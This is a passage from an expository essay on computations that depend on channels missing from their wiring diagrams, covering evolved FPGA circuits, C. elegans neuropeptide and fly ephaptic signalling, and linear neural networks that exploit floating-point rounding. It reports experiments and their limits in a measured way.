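The dependence on an oscilloscope is better established, and it arose in a different task. Layzell tried to evolve a NOT gate from random strings, with one transistor of each polarity available. After about 2,000 generations without progress, a working gate appeared, and some 50 generations later it scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000. But the circuit did not use the 0-volt line, so it appeared to have no complete path for the current and should not have worked.

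The missing path ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the gate's output. The instrument's input has a resistance of 10 million ohms to ground, and when he unplugged it, the gate stopped working. In a later simulation, the circuit worked with a simple resistor in the oscilloscope's place, which shows that the resistance alone was enough to explain why the gate needed the instrument. Replacing the transistors with others hardly changed the score, so the gate did not depend on the particular transistors with which it had evolved.

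The circuit's dependence on the oscilloscope is easy to miss, because an analyst who examines the circuit with the oscilloscope will always find it working. With all ten transistors available, Layzell later evolved another NOT gate, which worked without the oscilloscope.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. Unplugging the iron had probably sent a tiny disturbance through the supply and knocked the circuits out of the state they were in. The circuits did not need the iron to run, since they worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off.

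In further tests, the circuit failed to oscillate when the computer loaded it by setting the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the original order left an initial condition, such as a charge, that the circuit needed. The switches end in the same positions in both cases, so the wiring diagram is identical, and only a description that includes the board's starting state can distinguish them.

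The oscillators also depended on individual transistors. Swapping these for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Variation between transistors is a familiar problem in electronics. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but varies between 200 and 800 from one specimen to another. An engineer who knows the gain of one specimen can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The standard design needs about four times as many external components, but it works with any specimen whose gain exceeds a minimum. The evolutionary program tested its designs on only one set of transistors, so selection did not favour designs that would also work with others.

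### Whether a simulation could have found the radio

Bird and Layzell conclude from the radio that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor. The programmer of a simulation has to decide which features of the environment to include and how each can affect the simulated device. An evolutionary program can use those routes but cannot add another. Nobody had built a radio receiver into the motherboard, and a simulation of the board would have included radio waves only if its programmer had thought of them.

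Bird and Layzell knew of only one device before their evolved radio that had made its own sensor. In 1958 Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with platinum electrodes, in which threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current. He could train the threads in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although he had not designed any part as a microphone. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, and the reward determined which of these the device used.

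In the motherboard experiments, Layzell's simulated oscillators failed even though he had included every stray capacitance he expected. His simulated NOT gate worked, but by then he knew about the oscilloscope's effect and could include it. Simulation was useful for checking a channel that someone already suspected, but a failed simulation suggested only that something was missing, without identifying it.

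Evolution in simulation can find mechanisms that the programmer did not foresee, but it cannot find a signal that exists only in the laboratory. Thompson once evolved a 4 kHz oscillator in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. One cycle lasted some 250,000 times longer than a gate delay, and Layzell reports that the circuit did this by producing a slow beat from two closely matched fast oscillations. Nobody had put a slow timer into the model, but the simulated gates were enough to make one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes simulated creatures that exploited faults in a simulator's physics.

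Bird and Layzell also make a stronger version of this argument, based on a point by the biologist Richard Lewontin about ecological niches. They argue that a stimulus can be defined only in relation to something that responds to it, so no programmer could list all possible stimuli in advance. This conclusion seems too strong, because a simulation that calculated the electromagnetic field throughout the room would include radio waves even if its programmer had never thought of a copper track as an aerial. It would need physical laws and a description of the room, but no list of stimuli. Bird and Layzell reply that a simulation has to leave out most of the environment to be computable. This practical objection is convincing and is enough to explain why simulations did not find these channels, but it does not make finding them impossible in principle.

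### Evolving circuits under varied conditions

A circuit that works on only one board, in one room, has little practical use. Layzell considered several remedies in 1998. Restricting evolution to components that are insensitive to temperature would exclude too many useful circuits and might not work, since the gates of Thompson's chip were rated for a wide range of temperatures, but the tone discriminator evolved from them worked over a much narrower range. Heating and cooling the chip while testing each design would take too long, and rapid changes could damage the chip's packaging. The only practical method Layzell saw was to test every design on several chips held at different temperatures, which Thompson was already trying.

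According to Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, Thompson first listed the conditions that affected his tone discriminator: temperature, supply voltage, manufacturing variations, packaging, electronic surroundings, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He then took the final population from the original experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of these conditions. A degree of robustness evolved in four out of five cases, though nothing guaranteed that the circuits would work under every combination of conditions within the limits. Thompson called this apparatus the Evolvatron, according to Whitley and colleagues.

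The method removes only some omitted channels. If a circuit works on all five chips, it can't depend critically on a quirk that only one of them has. It may still depend on a stray capacitance that every chip of that type shares, which its logic diagram would also leave out. Success under varied conditions is therefore good evidence that a circuit will keep working under similar ones, but weak evidence that its diagram is complete. Layzell also worried that the method would limit the designs, because evolution can no longer use any physical effect that varies between chips.

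Gordon and Bentley describe another approach, by Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who found that transistor networks evolved on hardware might not work in simulation. The group therefore tested some circuits of each generation on hardware and others in a simulator, so that selection favoured designs that worked in both. Such a design may use other effects on the real chip, but those in the simulator are enough to produce the required behaviour. Koza and colleagues had the opposite problem. Many of the circuits they evolved in simulation could not be built because the simulator allowed extremely high currents.

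Engineers can also let a circuit fail and then repair it in place. In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2004) evolved new configurations for a chip while it was hot and recovered lost functions at temperatures of up to 280 °C. This is useful on a spacecraft, where nobody can replace the chip. But each recovered circuit is again adapted to the conditions in which it evolved.

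### Four chips of the same model

In 2021, Whitley and colleagues revived this kind of experiment on the Lattice iCE40, a current and inexpensive FPGA, and also checked whether this chip had the same sensitivities. They began with a hand-designed oscillator in which a signal passes through all 96 cells of the chip's central column in sequence. They loaded the same bits onto four chips of the same model, in a room at 20 °C and 45 per cent humidity, and let each chip reach its normal operating temperature. The oscillators ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of almost 6 per cent.

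That difference comes from the manufacture of the chips, not from evolution. It shows how much variation, hidden in a clocked design, is available for an evolved circuit to depend on.

Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator, restricting each cell to at most two inputs from its eight neighbours and a single logic function. The score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. The best circuit reached the target, but its output stayed at a high voltage and dipped at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements differed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. Because the score depended only on the number of pulses, irregular ones counted as much as regular ones. As with the radio, the circuit scored well with a signal that the experimenters would not have called an oscillation at the intended frequency.

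This circuit was much more sensitive to its chip than the one designed by hand. On two other chips it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to about 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at about 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. These tests covered only one evolved circuit on a handful of chips, so they cannot show how common such failures are. But they show that the dependence on individual chips and temperature was not limited to 1990s hardware, and that it persists even when experimenters greatly restrict the connections.

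### Devices whose couplings are part of the design

Some researchers use such effects on purpose. *Evolution in Materio* reports that Harding and Miller evolved electrical signals that made a liquid crystal act as an analogue filter. The crystal's molecules interact in ways that would be impractical to draw as a circuit, but the method needs only the crystal's response to each trial signal.

Physical neural networks apply a similar idea to machine learning. The experimenter encodes the data as light, voltage or vibration and sends it through a device. Some of the device's adjustable settings serve as the weights, and its physical response replaces the multiplications and nonlinear functions in a digital layer.

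Training a physical device is difficult because it has no written equations for backpropagation to use. In a digital network, backpropagation works backwards through the equations to calculate how each weight affects the error. Researchers often build a digital model of the device to supply these equations. If they train the model alone and copy the settings to the device, small inaccuracies can accumulate from layer to layer until the device performs badly. They can instead run each example through the device, measure the error there, and use the model only to estimate how to change the settings. The device's output then includes the effect of every coupling, including any missing from the model, so training can compensate for the missing couplings and the trained device can come to depend on them.

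The builders of such a device know that it computes with its physics, so an unexpected coupling no longer means that something has gone wrong, but they may still not know which couplings it uses. *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (Sekanina, 2005) makes a related point about evolved systems, which can meet their specification although in general nobody understands how or why they compute. Sekanina concludes that they cannot be classified as computing mechanisms. That depends on how much understanding the term should require, but the couplings are hard to identify under any definition.

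An analyst of a physical neural network has the digital model, the settings and the measured outputs, and can use the model as a first computation graph. To test it, the analyst can make the same change to a setting in the model and on the device, compare the results, and repeat the comparison at another temperature or on a second copy of the device. If the results differ by more than the measurement noise, the model is wrong or incomplete. Agreement is harder to interpret because some interactions between parts of the device have no setting, so the analyst cannot fix their values.

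## Nerve signals that the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

The analyst of an evolved chip has a diagram of its parts but rarely enough measurements to check it. Biologists have both for part of one animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The same 302 neurons appear in every worm, so each neuron has its own name. In 1986 researchers produced the first map of the connections between them, called a connectome, which neuroscientists use as a computation graph. In 2023 a group at Princeton University published measurements of how activity in one neuron of the worm's head affects the others. Some of these effects depend on molecules that drift between neurons, a route the connectome does not include.

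### Synapses, gap junctions and neuropeptides

At a chemical synapse, a neuron releases a transmitter that crosses a narrow gap and excites or inhibits the next neuron. At a gap junction, small pores join two neurons and let current flow directly between them. The worm's connectome, which researchers traced from electron microscope images, includes both kinds of connection.

Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids that a neuron stores in small sacs called dense-core vesicles and can release away from any synapse. They diffuse through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron within reach that has a matching receptor. Mapping the connections between neurons can't reveal this extrasynaptic signalling, because the sending and receiving neurons need not touch.

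A connectome also doesn't show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The worm's AFD neuron can inhibit the neuron AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY because it also signals with peptides. So when a prediction based on the wiring fails, the graph may be missing a connection, or the analyst may have given the wrong strength or sign to an existing one.

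### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used worms modified so that light could activate any neuron it struck. Each neuron also glowed more brightly as its calcium level rose, which indicates activity. Coloured markers let the experimenters recognise each neuron. They immobilised a worm, aimed a pulse of light lasting 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at a single neuron, and recorded the responses of the others. They stimulated another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

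Recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. The order within a pair matters, since A can affect B without B affecting A. Randi and colleagues called a pair functionally connected only if the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and 1,310 pairs (6 per cent) met this standard. A separate test identified pairs with a reliable lack of response. Many pairs passed neither test, so 1,310 is a minimum for the number of connected pairs.

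The wiring explained part of the result. Directly connected neurons were the most likely to affect each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons grew. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, whereas a measured response includes the effects of every path between them, so the experimenters simulated the whole network for comparison. They took the strengths of connections from the connectome and their signs from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with strong simulated responses tended to respond more strongly in the worm, but agreement over all pairs was poor. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average response every time, was below 0 even after the experimenters rescaled the simulation's predictions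 by the best single factor.

They then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measured responses, but allowed no connection outside the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor. This suggested that the diagram was missing some connections, although the fit's simplifying assumptions could also have been at fault.

### Blocking the release of peptides

To test for missing connections, Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements on 18 mutant worms without a working *unc-31* gene. This gene encodes a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents, so the mutation impairs signalling by peptides and by monoamines, a group of transmitters that includes serotonin. Signals through ordinary synapses and gap junctions should continue. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs was functionally connected in the mutants than in normal worms. The mutants' responses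 also agreed better with the wiring diagram, as one would expect if the mutation had blocked a channel that the diagram omits, though the agreement was still not good.

The neuron RID provides clearer evidence. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect the neurons URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. These three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and depend on single-contact synapses. Each of those synapses appears in only one of the four worms whose wiring researchers had mapped.

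The experimenters also searched all the data for pairs of neurons with a functional connection in normal worms and a reliable lack of response in the mutants. Failing to detect a response in the mutants was not enough. They found 53 such pairs, including one in which the neuron M3L activates URYVL although no synapse or gap junction joins them. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss any pair that communicates both through peptides and through synapses or gap junctions.

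These signals were about as fast as the others in the atlas, and some took effect in less than a second. Biologists had known peptides mainly for changing neurons' excitability over longer periods. An analyst could treat those slow changes as background conditions and still use the wiring diagram to explain what happens from one second to the next, but that explanation has to include a peptide that activates a neuron within a second.

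The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15, so their signalling may differ too. The mutants had also lacked the protein throughout their lives, so their nervous systems had time to adapt. The experiment measured neurons' responses in immobilised worms, so it does not show how much a worm's behaviour relies on the 53 connections. However, the measured responses predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring did.

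### A map of possible peptide signals

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the same channel by drawing a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second has a receptor for it, and the two are close enough for the peptide to travel between them. Laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor had shown which ones react. Excluding weak reactions left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. Gene expression data showed which neurons use each gene.

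No one had measured how far the peptides travel, so the researchers inferred it from where their receptors are. They considered 23 receptors that each respond to only one peptide. If peptides reached only neurons in physical contact with the source, 21 of these receptors would be on at least one neuron that could never receive the signal. An animal is unlikely to make so many useless receptors, so peptides probably travel further. The researchers then analysed two maps, the more cautious of which allows signals only between neurons that run through the same bundle of fibres.

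Even this map contains 34 per cent of all possible connections, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Only about 5 per cent of the neuron pairs it connects also have a chemical synapse. The two CAN neurons are an extreme case. They have no chemical synapses and are almost absent from the wiring diagram, but they have many incoming and outgoing peptide connections. Killing them is fatal to the worm, which shows that a neuron's place in the wiring diagram is a poor guide to its importance, although the cells might be essential for some reason other than their peptide signals.

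The peptide map shows which signals could occur, but not whether or when a neuron releases enough peptide to affect another. The atlas supplies some of that evidence, and its results match the map for the AVD neurons. They are among the 25 best-connected neurons on the map and appear often among the 53 pairs that Randi and colleagues found by stimulation.

### How much the wires explain

The network of measured signals is also organised differently from the wiring. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) grouped the 188 neurons of the head by similar patterns of connection, and found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the measured signals. The similarity between the two groupings was 0.105, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical. The clear exception was the pharynx, the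 worm's feeding organ, whose neurons formed a group in both. The pharynx has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, but in the signalling data it interacted with other groups much more than its wiring would suggest.

This mismatch could arise even if the connectome includes every connection. Signals can pass through several neurons in turn, so a neuron can affect others it isn't directly wired to. Some synapses may also have no effect for long periods because the receiving neuron lacks the right receptors.

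Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues, from the same Princeton laboratory, found that the wiring can explain most of the responses. Their model, described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, calculates each neuron's activity from that of the neurons wired to it, with connection strengths fitted to part of the atlas data. They tested it on worms not used for fitting. Even genetically identical worms respond differently, so they compared the model's accuracy with how well the measured responses could be reproduced, and the model did 92 per cent as well. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, by passing signals through intermediate neurons. Models with a shuffled wiring diagram did much worse, and adding connections absent from the real diagram brought no improvement.

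Leifer, who also led the work on the atlas, told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires" (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*). So the poor agreement in 2023 probably came more from wrong connection strengths, wrong signs and wrong assumptions about dynamics than from missing connections.

A model can fit the data well and still lack a real connection. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto B, B has one onto C, and A also excites C with a peptide. A model without the peptide can still match C's response to A if its synapse from B to C is made too strong. An experimenter could detect the error by stimulating B alone and seeing C respond less than predicted, or by blocking the peptide and seeing C stop responding to A. The atlas lacks data for a third of the pairs, so it would not reveal every such error. Extra connections did not improve the model,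 which is evidence against widespread errors of this kind but does not rule them out for particular pairs. For RID and its targets, the mutants provide direct evidence that vesicle release matters. Creamer accepts that extrasynaptic signalling may account for a small share of the total, but told The Transmitter that "for any individual connection it may be very important". He added that differences between worms could hide some of it.

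Missing channels are easier to see in a model with no fitted parameters, because adjustable connection strengths might compensate for the gaps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of the fruit fly's nervous system that uses the connectome as it stands and controls a simulated body. A pathway carried signals if it supplied about 2 per cent or more of its target's input. Where the simulation failed to reproduce known biology, it did so because the wiring diagram omits an electrical synapse and ongoing activity.

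### Smell neurons that inhibit each other without a synapse

Neurons can also affect each other through the electric fields around them, an interaction biologists call ephaptic coupling. It is hard to study because most neurons that interact this way also have synapses or gap junctions between them. The fruit fly's smell neurons are an exception. They sit in groups of up to four inside tiny hairs on the antenna, and electron microscopy has revealed no synapses or gap junctions between neurons in the same hair.

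Su, Menuz and colleagues (2012), in *Non-synaptic inhibition between grouped neurons in an olfactory circuit*, exposed a hair on a fly that contained two neurons to a constant odour, which made neuron A fire about 37 times a second. They added a half-second pulse of a second odour, which excited neuron B. While B was firing, A fired much less. This inhibition came from B, not from the second odour acting directly on A, because it disappeared in flies whose B neurons the researchers had genetically killed. Activating B with light instead of an odour also inhibited A.

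The experimenters ruled out a synaptic route. They made the neurons produce tetanus toxin, which stops synapses from releasing transmitter, and confirmed from the flies' behaviour that the toxin worked. B still inhibited A about as strongly as before. The inhibition also persisted in antennae cut from the head, so it did not pass through the brain. Adding cadmium to the fluid inside the hair, to block any synapses there, had little if any effect on the inhibition. Gap junctions were also unlikely to explain it, since they would probably have made A fire more.

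Van der Goes van Naters (2013), in *Inhibition among olfactory receptor neurons*, explains how the inhibition could work. The sensitive ends of both neurons lie in the same fluid, which is about 30 to 35 millivolts more positive than the fluid around the cell bodies. When an odour opens channels in a neuron, current flows in from the shared fluid and makes the neuron fire. Current flowing into B lowers the shared fluid's voltage, so less current enters A through each of its open channels, and A fires more slowly. Two electronic parts that share a power supply lead interact in much the same way.

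If this is right, joining two hairs with a wire should make neurons in one inhibit neurons in the other. Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons*, tested this by pushing a tungsten electrode through two neighbouring hairs. Exciting a neuron in one hair then inhibited neurons in the other, and the effect stopped when they withdrew the electrode from one of the hairs. An electrode carries current but no transmitter, so electrical coupling is enough to produce the inhibition. No comparable experiment identified how the grey cells in Thompson's chip have their effect.

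Zhang and colleagues also found that the larger neuron in a hair usually has the stronger influence. In one type of hair, strong stimulation of the larger neuron changed the shared voltage by about 23 millivolts, compared with about 10 for the smaller neuron. A graph of this interaction would therefore have to include the sizes of the cells as well as an extra connection.

The fly's behaviour appears to rely on this channel. One type of hair contains a neuron that responds to vinegar, which attracts flies, and another that responds to carbon dioxide, which repels them. Su and colleagues blocked the vinegar neuron's synapses with tetanus toxin, and the flies lost their attraction to vinegar. But when both arms of a maze contained carbon dioxide, the flies still preferred the arm that also contained vinegar. This preference disappeared in mutants whose vinegar neurons could not respond at all.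 The simplest explanation is that the vinegar neuron with blocked synapses could not signal the brain but still electrically inhibited its neighbour, which made the carbon dioxide less repellent.

According to the wiring diagram, the toxin removes all of the vinegar neuron's outgoing connections, so the neuron should no longer affect the fly's behavior. An analyst who relied on the diagram would have attributed the remaining preference to another neuron that responds to vinegar.

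### What neuroscientists had already conceded

There is good evidence that neuroscientists never thought the wiring diagram was complete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* begins by warning that wiring diagrams, though probably necessary, may not be enough to understand a nervous system. *Family of FLP Peptides in Caenorhabditis elegans and Related Nematodes*, a review of one group of neuropeptides, states that the nervous system is more complex than the connectome suggests because peptides and hormones act over long distances. In 2016, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* described the importance of signalling outside synapses as well established.

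The measurements indicate which predictions from the wiring diagram will fail and by how much, which we can't tell just from knowing that the diagram is incomplete. They identify particular pairs of neurons and show that some of the missing signals act within a second. The fitted model suggests that the wires account for most of the responses in the head. A researcher can therefore reasonably start from the wiring to explain the general flow of activity there, but not to find out what the neuron RID does.

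The concession was also less widespread in practice than these statements suggest. In 2021 researchers compared recordings of the whole worm brain with the connectome and found no correlation between the two. Eviatar Yemini, who led the study, told The Transmitter that the result was very controversial and that some colleagues could not believe it. *Connectomes*, a recent review, describes a connectome as specifying which neurons can affect one another, so that experiments are needed only to measure how strongly they do. But the fly's smell neurons affect each other without any connection that a connectome would record.

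## Linear networks that compute with rounding error

A programmer can list every operation in an artificial neural network, but even a complete list can mislead, because a computer's addition and multiplication differ slightly from exact arithmetic. In 2017 Jakob Foerster, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, trained a network made only of linear operations. With exact arithmetic, such a network can do no more than a single linear layer. Foerster's network classified handwritten digits better than a linear network trained in the usual way, apparently because the software replaced extremely small numbers with zero.

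### Why linear layers collapse into one

An ordinary layer computes φ(Wz + b). Without the nonlinear function φ, two layers in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single layer with weights W₂W₁ and added constants W₂b₁ + b₂. Repeating this step reduces any number of layers to one. Mathematicians call such a function affine, and call it linear only if the constants are zero, but machine learning researchers often use "linear" for both.

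A stack of linear layers, however deep, computes an affine function, so it can't compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For any affine function f(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y + b, the sums f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) and f(0, 1) + f(1, 0) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. For XOR, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. Designers put a nonlinear function between layers to avoid this limit.

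The proof multiplies out a bracket and regroups a sum. Both steps are valid for exact numbers, but with rounding they can change the result. The change is usually tiny, but *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) points out that even a few operations can produce an arbitrarily large relative error.

### How a computer stores very small numbers

The common 32-bit format, called float32, uses one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction. A normal number has the form

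± 1.m₁m₂…m₂₃ × 2ᵉ

where each m is a binary digit and e runs from −126 to 127. The smallest positive normal number is therefore 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Call it min. The next number above it is larger by only 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the gap between 0 and min is 2²³ times as wide as the gap just above min. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), which describes Foerster's experiment, gives this ratio as 2²⁰, but the 23 fraction bits imply 2²³, about 8.4 million.

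The format can fill the gap with subnormal numbers, which drop the leading 1 and continue down to zero in even steps of 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Some hardware lets programmers turn them off with a setting called flush to zero, which changes any result smaller in size than min to 0. According to OpenAI, the machine learning library TensorFlow used this setting for its own operations, such as addition and division. Matrix multiplication ran in a separate library, cuBLAS, which kept subnormal numbers.

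OpenAI gives two examples of how flushing small numbers to zero breaks ordinary algebra. In the first, a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min, where min is the smallest normal floating-point number. Adding first gives a + b = 0.9 min, which the hardware flushes to 0, so (a + b) × c = 0. Multiplying first gives a × c = 0.4 and b × c = 0.5, which sum to 0.9. The example works only if a and b are already in memory as subnormal numbers and the hardware flushes only the results of operations.

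The second example uses only addition, with a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. The exact sum is 1.9 min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which becomes 0, and adding c then gives min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which also becomes 0, and adding a then gives 2.5 min. With subnormal numbers switched on, both orders would give 1.9 min.

### Foerster's network

Foerster used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and an output layer of 10, one for each digit, with no nonlinear function anywhere. To bring its activations close to min, the program divided them by s = 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the result by s at the end:

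h₁ = (xW₁ + b₁) / s

h₂ = h₁W₂ + b₂ / s

o = (h₂W₃ + b₃ / s) × s

On exact numbers, s cancels and the output is an affine function of the pixels.

The published code shows what flush to zero does here. Let v be one entry of xW₁ + b₁. Dividing it by 2¹²⁵ gives a result smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ whenever v is smaller than one half in size, and the hardware then replaces that result with zero. Division by a power of two is otherwise exact, so in the original units each activation passes through the function

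T(v) = 0 if |v| < 1/2, and T(v) = v otherwise

This function is nonlinear, since T(0.4) is 0 but T(0.8) is 0.8. Adding the constants in the later layers is also a TensorFlow operation, so its results pass through T as well. If u₁ and u₂ are the hidden activations multiplied back by s, the program computes

u₁ = T(xW₁ + b₁)

u₂ = T(u₁W₂ + T(b₂))

o = T(u₂W₃ + T(b₃))

A constant of 0.3 in the second or third layer has no effect, because the program divides it by s before adding it.

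The computation graph drawn from the code has the right parts and connections but leaves out an interaction between the inputs. In an affine function, brightening one pixel changes each output by a fixed amount, regardless of the other pixels. But in the running program, the other pixels help determine whether an activation exceeds one half, and so whether brightening that one has any effect.

### Why the training method mattered

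Backpropagation computes each operation's derivative from a formula. For division by s, the formula gives 1/s everywhere, but the real operation is flat wherever T is zero and jumps at the edges of that range. Backpropagation would therefore train the network as if it were linear and provide no information about how to use T.

Foerster used evolution strategies, a family of methods that need no derivatives. In its common form, the method makes n slightly altered copies of the network, runs each one and measures its score. It then estimates the best direction in which to change the weights as

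g = (1 / nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where θ is the list of all weights, εᵢ is a random direction, σ is the size of the alteration and F is the score. Directions that led to high scores count for more in the sum. Because F comes from running the program, it includes everything the arithmetic does, just as Thompson's scores included the physics of the chip.

The linear network reached 94 per cent accuracy on the training images and 92 per cent on the test images when trained by backpropagation. It reached more than 99 per cent in training and 96.7 per cent on the test when trained with evolution strategies and activations small enough to be rounded to zero.

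The first pair of figures is probably close to the best an affine function can do. Fitting one affine function with the usual measure of error involves no false optima in which training could get stuck. A different training method alone is therefore unlikely to explain a rise to more than 99 per cent, and T is the obvious alternative explanation.

But the experiment changed both the training method and the use of tiny activations, and OpenAI reports no test that separates their effects. The most direct test would be to run the trained weights again in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers around 2⁻¹²⁶ are far above the smallest representable values, or on the same hardware with subnormal numbers switched on everywhere. A fall in accuracy would show that the network relies on flush to zero. Another control would be to multiply the three trained layers together into one affine function and measure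 its accuracy. A third would be to train the same network with evolution strategies but without the division by s. OpenAI also doesn't state how many times Foerster repeated the training, or how much the results varied.

### An experiment with half-precision numbers

A later experiment, in Tom Murphy VII's *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), did include the second of these controls. The full paper is in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*. SIGBOVIK is a humorous conference that welcomes "serious realizations of joke ideas". Murphy's idea dated back some 20 years to a class where a professor explained why a network needs nonlinear functions, and Murphy objected that computers round numbers.

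Murphy used half precision, a 16-bit format with only 10 fraction bits. Its rounding errors are large even for numbers of ordinary size, so Murphy did not need to work close to zero. Between 128 and 256, for example, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125. Adding 128 to 0.3 and then subtracting 128 therefore gives 0.25, and the function x + 128 − 128 is a step function.

A staircase function is hard to train with because it is flat almost everywhere. Murphy's main function, called grad1, multiplies its input by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then once by 1.3232421875. In exact arithmetic, this multiplies the input by about 1.0365. In half precision, the numbers between 1/2 and 1 are 1/2048 apart. Each multiplication should reduce x by x/2048, which is at least half a step and less than a full one, so rounding makes it a full step. After 500 multiplications, an input of 1 has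 become 1 − 500/2048, or about 0.756, instead of the 0.783 that exact arithmetic would give. Numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 are half as far apart, so they lose half as much each time. The function's graph is a zigzag that alternates between two slopes.

Murphy trained the networks by backpropagation, but replaced the formula's constant slope with a table of smoothed slopes measured from the zigzag. Training can therefore use rounding error without evolution strategies if it is given a suitable derivative. For comparison, Murphy trained networks of the same design with other functions, including the identity, which returns its input unchanged, and leaky ReLU, an ordinary nonlinear function. Murphy also flattened the linear networks by multiplying out their layers into the single layer that would be equivalent on exact numbers.

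| Function between layers | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Chess positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| grad1, flattened | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |
| Identity | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| Identity, flattened | 81.98% | 41.04% | 75.98% |

The first two columns of results show the share of test images the network classified correctly. The last shows the share of positions in which the network agreed with a strong chess program about which side was ahead. On the chess task, grad1 did better than any of the ordinary nonlinear functions Murphy tried.

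Flattening removes the rounding error that accumulates in grad1, and accuracy on the MNIST digits drops from 97 to 39 per cent, which is direct evidence that the network relies on this error. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. The exact version of grad1 multiplies by 1.0365, which is a poor approximation even to the general slope of the zigzag, so flattening also upsets the scale of every layer. The network with the identity function is a better guide to what a linear network could have learned, but it reached only 82 per cent, ten points below the linear network that OpenAI reports. Murphy shifted the training images, added noise, and used an output layer described in the paper as a poor choice for this task. Some of the 15-point advantage of grad1 over the identity may therefore reflect a training setup that was especially bad for linear networks.

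The identity networks also ran in half precision, so their results contained rounding error too. Flattening them changed the accuracy by 0.02 points on the digits and 0.03 on the photographs, in opposite directions. These differences amount to two or three images in 10,000, too few to support the hint Murphy sees in them that deep networks may use rounding internally. If anything, the results are evidence that ordinary training does not make networks rely on rounding, even in a coarse format, when nothing in the training method rewards it.

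### What floating-point networks can represent

These experiments used particular functions on particular tasks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a general result about what such networks can compute. Take any function f of d real inputs, and let f̂ be the same function with its value rounded to the nearest floating-point number. For a wide class of activation functions, there is a network ν that satisfies

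ν(x) = f̂(x)

for every x whose d entries are floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. The match is perfect, and f does not even have to be continuous. The class includes ReLU and the sigmoid, which are standard nonlinear functions, and also the identity. A network of purely linear layers, run with floating-point arithmetic, can therefore represent any rounded function on this range.

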